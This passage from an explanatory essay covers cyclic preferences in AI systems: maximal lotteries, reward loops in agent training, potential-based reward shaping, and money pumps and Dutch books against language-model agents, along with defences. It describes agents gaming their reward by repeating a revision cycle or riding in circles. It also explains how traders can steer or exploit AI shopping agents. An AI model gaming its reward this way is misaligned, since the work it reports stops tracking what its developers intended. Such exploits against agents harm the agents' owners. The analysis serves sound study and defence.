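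Umer and colleagues report the largest gain, but they were mainly trying to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to exploit whatever its reward overvalues, such as length. Their preference model gives each answer three pairs of numbers. For each prompt, they generate eight answers, rate them separately on each pair and put the ratings on a common scale, so that no single quality can dominate. If training starts to concentrate on one pair, a controller reduces that pair's weight and holds the language model closer to its starting behaviour.

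This seems to work. The trained model's answers were shorter than those from any other method tested with a reward or preference model, and without the controller its score would have been 3.7 points lower. But the method scored only 44.2% with one pair of numbers instead of three, even though one pair is enough to represent a cycle, as the clock face shows. So most of the improvement probably comes from judging several qualities separately. The experiments also used only one starting model and one set of preference data.

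So developers can train a language model with a preference model that represents cycles, and the language model may well perform better. There is much less evidence that the cycles themselves cause the improvement.

### What the lottery guarantees

The maximal lottery's guarantee covers single comparisons, not a series of offers. It also assumes that the rival chooses a policy before seeing which answer the lottery has drawn. A rival who sees the answer first can always reply with one that beats it: C against A, A against B, or B against C. In our example, that rival would win 65% of the time.

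The guarantee also holds only on average. By design, one user in six gets C, although 90% of raters prefer B. Giving C occasionally stops a rival from gaining by always giving A, but that doesn't help the user, who asked for a good answer and isn't playing against a rival.

Every answer in the cycle loses to another, so any method of choosing among them will select an answer that loses to an available alternative. If the cycle exists only because raters disagree, a random choice can be a fair compromise between them. Random choice is harder to defend if "better" itself is cyclic, because the system then always gives an answer that is worse than an available alternative. In Fishburn's theory the *lottery* over answers is unbeaten, but the user receives only a single answer drawn from it.

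The lottery at least avoids some clearly bad choices. It would never give Thoma the Garden apartment with a pointless $10 fee, assuming the fee doesn't improve how Garden compares with the other apartments, because Garden without the fee would do at least as well against every rival and better against some.

Whether it avoids torture is less certain. Suppose raters are equally sure of every comparison among Handfield's twelve pains. If each pain beats the next two and loses to the rest of those after it, the lottery chooses with equal probability among the five mildest, the same five that the uncovered set permits. But if each beats the next six, the lottery chooses with equal probability among eleven of the twelve, including the torture. A system trained perfectly on that target would choose torture one time in eleven, even when the mosquito bite was available.

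## How can a system trained on a cyclic target be exploited?

The maximal lottery's guarantee covers only one comparison at a time. An AI agent that edits a document, works through a list of apartments or deals with sellers makes many comparisons in a row, and a cycle can then lead to large losses. Exploiting the cycle often requires an opponent, but an agent in training can also exploit its own reward.

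### A reward for every lap

Suppose developers train an agent to improve a draft one revision at a time. After each revision, a preference model compares the new version with the old one, and the agent's reward is the new version's margin of victory. In the uneven example from the last two sections, raters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, a margin of 0.2. They prefer B to C by 0.8, and C to A by 0.2. An agent that starts with C can turn it into B, B into A, and A back into C. This cycle earns 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 and leaves the draft unchanged, so the agent maximizes its reward by repeating the cycle for as long as it can.

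Making later rewards count for less doesn't solve the problem, because every step of the lap earns a reward and stopping earns none. Developers could penalize each revision, but the penalty would have to be more than 0.4 to make the lap's net reward negative, and the agent would then also ignore real improvements with smaller margins.

Giving each option a single score avoids the loop. In this example, the reward model's scores were 0.42 for B, 0 for A and −0.42 for C. If the reward is the change in score, turning C into B adds 0.84, and turning B into A and then A into C reduces the total by 0.42 each time, so the total reward for a full cycle is zero.

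Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. They were studying *reward shaping*, in which developers add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Their method gives each state of the world a number Φ, called its *potential*. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives:

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

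Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Potential works like height on a hill walk, where the climbs and descents cancel out by the time you return to your starting point. If we add up the discounted extra rewards along any route, what the agent gains by entering a state cancels what it loses by leaving. The total that remains depends only on where the agent started, so the extra rewards can't change which behaviour is best.

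Leaving γ out of the formula would make the reward exploitable. If γ were 0.9 and developers rewarded the plain difference in potential, gaining 3 points now and losing them one step later would be worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, and an agent could collect that gain repeatedly.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any extra reward that isn't a difference in potential may make a worse behaviour optimal, unless developers know more about the agent's environment. The margins in a cycle can't be differences in potential, because they add up to more than zero over a full cycle and differences in potential always add up to zero.

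*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known example of such a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

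Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns an extra 3. One move forward and one move back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If moving back also loses an extra 3 points, riding back and forth no longer gains points.

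The bicycle agent's loop came from a missing penalty rather than a cyclic notion of "better". But the mathematics is the same, and the case shows that reinforcement learning can find a loop that keeps earning reward.

Developers can use a cyclic preference model and still remove the loop by comparing every version with the same reference version. Each version's win rate against the reference can then serve as its potential. But when preferences are cyclic, as with the language-model judges described earlier, the ranking depends on which reference the developers choose.

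### Whoever sets the order picks the winner

Someone who controls the order of comparisons has the same power. Temkin's car buyer, who discards the loser of each comparison, is in the same position as Thoma at her apartment viewings. If three models form a cycle, the last one shown wins. To sell A, a dealer can show B and C first, so that B eliminates C, the only model that beats A.

Adding more cars doesn't protect the buyer. Suppose three of the seven models form a cycle and each of them beats the other four. The dealer only has to present those three in the right order and can put the rest anywhere. Temkin points out that people are often more confident about which of two cars is better than about how good each one is. The buyer could therefore be confident in all six comparisons, and right about them, and still end up with whichever of the three cars the dealer chose.

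A buyer who discards losers can even end up with something plainly worse than an option she already discarded. If the estate agent shows Thoma the Garden apartment, then Lake, then Brick, and then Garden with the pointless $10 fee, she ends up paying the fee for an apartment she rejected when it had no fee.

A developer who uses an elimination contest to choose among a system's answers faces the same problem, though noise weakens the effect. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each comparison in the uneven example.

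| Answer | Chance of winning if it enters last | Chance of winning if it enters earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 24% |
| B | 70% | 36% |
| C | 40% | 6% |

Each answer gains 34 percentage points by entering last. Part of this gain comes from the order of comparisons rather than the cycle, because the last answer has to win only one comparison. Even if raters tossed coins, it would win 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. Shuffling the order stops anyone from controlling the result, but luck then determines the winner.

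The order of comparison is only one way to steer an AI agent. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), Cherep and colleagues gave language models a decision task designed for people and varied the defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. The models responded far more strongly than people to the nudges, whether these led to a better or a worse payoff. Some recent reasoning models were about as sensitive as people, but only in some configurations and using a lot of computation. A seller may therefore be able to influence an agent's choice without a cycle, though a cycle makes the influence more reliable.

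### What a trader could take

If an AI agent rents apartments for Thoma and considers each offer separately, a trader can use the standard money pump on it. If the agent foresees the offers, the trader needs something like the upfront money pump.

A trader may not need to arrange the offers. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) works out how much someone could extract from a consumer's ordinary purchases. In a version of the paper's example, a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. When the prices are reversed, she buys two apples and one pear. She spends $5 each time, though the other basket would have cost $4. Her purchases suggest that she prefers each basket to the other, which is a cycle of two.

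A trader with some stock can sell her the basket she wants on each occasion and buy the cheaper one to replace it. After both purchases, the trader has the same stock as before and $2 more. Lanier and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can earn as much as one who predicts every purchase. This puts the owner of an AI shopping agent at risk, because strangers could learn its habits by testing a copy of the same model.

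### Must language models have cycles?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are guaranteed to be exploitable in this way because of how they choose words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random using those probabilities. Goldstein imagines a model that is uncertain how to rank three actions. The table compares his example with a second, equally uncertain model.

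| | Goldstein's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 40% | 40% |
| Ranking C, A, B | 20% | 20% |
| Ranking B, C, A | 20% | – |
| Ranking C, B, A | 20% | – |
| Ranking A, C, B | – | 20% |
| Ranking B, A, C | – | 20% |
| **Chooses A over B** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **Chooses B over C** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Chooses C over A** | **60%** | **20%** |

If Goldstein's model always gives the more likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it would pay a small price for each swap. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with the model's possible rankings in place of voters.

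Uncertainty makes such cycles possible, but whether they occur depends on how the rankings disagree. The second model spreads its probability just as widely as the first, but its likelier answers follow the ranking A, B, C. Goldstein's claim that spreading probability over enough rankings guarantees a cycle is therefore too strong, and he says later that much depends on whether the likely rankings largely agree. In the tests described earlier, Song and colleagues also found little evidence of intransitive choices among gambles, which fits badly with a guarantee.

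He makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose a model has three hypotheses about two events that can't both happen.

| How likely the model thinks the hypothesis is | Chance of event 1 | Chance of event 2 | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If we ask about each column separately, the model's most likely answers are 30%, 40% and 30%. A bookmaker can sell the model a bet that pays $100 on event 1 for $30 and another that pays $100 on event 2 for $40, then buy a bet that pays $100 on "either" from it for $30. The bookmaker makes $40 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

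Goldstein thinks that choosing the likeliest text differs in kind from averaging or weighing values. But developers can train a model to do the averaging and state the result, and a model that reasons before it answers can write out the calculation. He replies that to predict text accurately, a model must stay uncertain about the next word. This reply is more convincing for a model trained only to predict text than for one trained further to give good answers.

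His argument is stronger when the model draws its answers at random, because a trader can then repeat an offer until the model accepts. Suppose a model agrees to give up Lake and $1 for Garden in 80% of sessions, and to give up Garden and $1 for Lake in 20%. If the trader makes each offer in a new session, a round trip takes 6.25 offers on average and earns the trader $2. The model's usual choices contain no cycle, so making its preferences transitive would not stop the trader.

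Both routes depend on separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that a model could stay consistent within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. On this view, each conversation may have a coherent agent even if the model as a whole does not. A trader can avoid this consistency by starting a new conversation for every offer, provided the agent's purchases carry over from one to the next.

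Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. Relying on this would be risky because a system capable enough to be dangerous could probably keep a record of its trades, and criminals could use the same weakness against harmless systems.

### Has anyone pumped an AI agent?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a trader took real money from an AI agent by leading it through a cycle of trades. The closest may be a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they found that money pumps can directly exploit language models' intransitive preferences, and Dutch books their inconsistent probabilities. Andrews does not say how much any model lost.

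Better figures are available for probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to forecast the next day's return on various shares, with each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the combined range, when the correct sum is 78.33%.

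The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Profits were higher when Andrews and Sarkar asked about logically connected events, such as returns on several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase them tenfold. Nobody placed any bets, and inconsistent forecasts aren't cyclic preferences, but the results show that answers from separate sessions can be inconsistent enough to exploit.

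In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested something closer to a money pump. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. If it prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle. A trader could then charge it to swap the improved A for B, then B for A, then A for the improved A.

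OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of these tests without reasoning and 58% with it. The full-sized model passed 41% without reasoning and 59% with it. These pass rates may overstate how exploitable the models are. A series of seven versions fails if a better version wins even slightly less often than a worse one, for example 48% of the time instead of 50%, and a trader could hardly rely on such a small reversal.

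Other results suggest that an exploiter would gain little. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. It scored above 0.997 in all four areas tested, on an index with a maximum of 1, and did better than people in similar experiments. The study used fairly few budgets, though, and Andrews expects tests with more goods to be more demanding.

### Why people are rarely pumped

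People's preferences are sometimes inconsistent too, but this seldom appears to ruin them. For *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature and found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitivity. None demonstrated a person being continually exploited because of intransitive choices.

In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses lottery A over lottery B but asks a higher price to sell B, such as $5 for B and $3 for A. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on reversals and related effects, only four tested whether people lost money this way, and in all four the trading reduced either the number of reversals or their cost. In one, the share of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after nine. In another, only 2 of 54 participants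 still showed reversals after three rounds.

The lack of a demonstrated money pump is weak evidence, since few researchers may have tried to run one. The four trading studies are more informative, because they suggest that people learn quickly once inconsistency costs them money. But people have to remember a loss to learn from it. An AI agent that starts every session afresh can make the same mistake each time, and so can every other copy of it. AI agents may therefore lack this protection unless developers build it in.

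### Memory, limits and full menus

The simplest defence is to keep a record of past trades and forbid the agent from paying for anything it has given up. Thoma's agent could then swap Garden for Lake and Lake for Brick, but it would refuse to pay $10 to get Garden back. The record has to be stored with the customer's account, because a trader can start a new conversation. The rule doesn't stop the upfront pump, in which the agent pays before giving anything up, and a trader could get around the rule by offering a nearly identical apartment next door instead of Garden.

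Spending limits work even when nobody has foreseen the exploit, but they only cap the loss. If each customer's agent can spend $20 on fees per booking, a trader who exploits 100,000 customers can still take $2 million. A low limit also blocks worthwhile upgrades, so it works best when the agent can exceed it with its owner's approval.

An agent that collects all the options before comparing any of them can't be manipulated through the order in which they are presented. This takes more work, since comparing every pair of seven cars takes 21 comparisons instead of six. The agent also needs a rule for choosing within a cycle, and it must not reopen the decision when a new offer arrives.

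Even then, someone may control what goes on the list. If a landlord hides Lake, Thoma's agent chooses Garden over Brick; if he hides Brick, it chooses Lake; and if he hides Garden, it chooses Brick. He can therefore rent her any of the three by hiding just one apartment. If her preferences were transitive, he would have to hide two to rent her the one she likes least. Buchanan and Foster found that adding options can matter too. Adding an investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but this affected its choice only when it was nearly indifferent between them.

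Developers could also train the weakness away. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a language model alongside a small "trader" network that looks for guaranteed profits in the model's stated probabilities, and penalising the model whenever the trader succeeds. After training, a separate check would look for profitable bets around each answer, and the model would decline to answer if it found any. Andrews similarly suggests penalising models for inconsistent choices, but warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible values.

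Such a penalty removes cycles from whatever part of a system it covers. Developers who want the system to report cyclic judgements faithfully could apply the penalty only to the part that spends money, and not to the part that compares outcomes.
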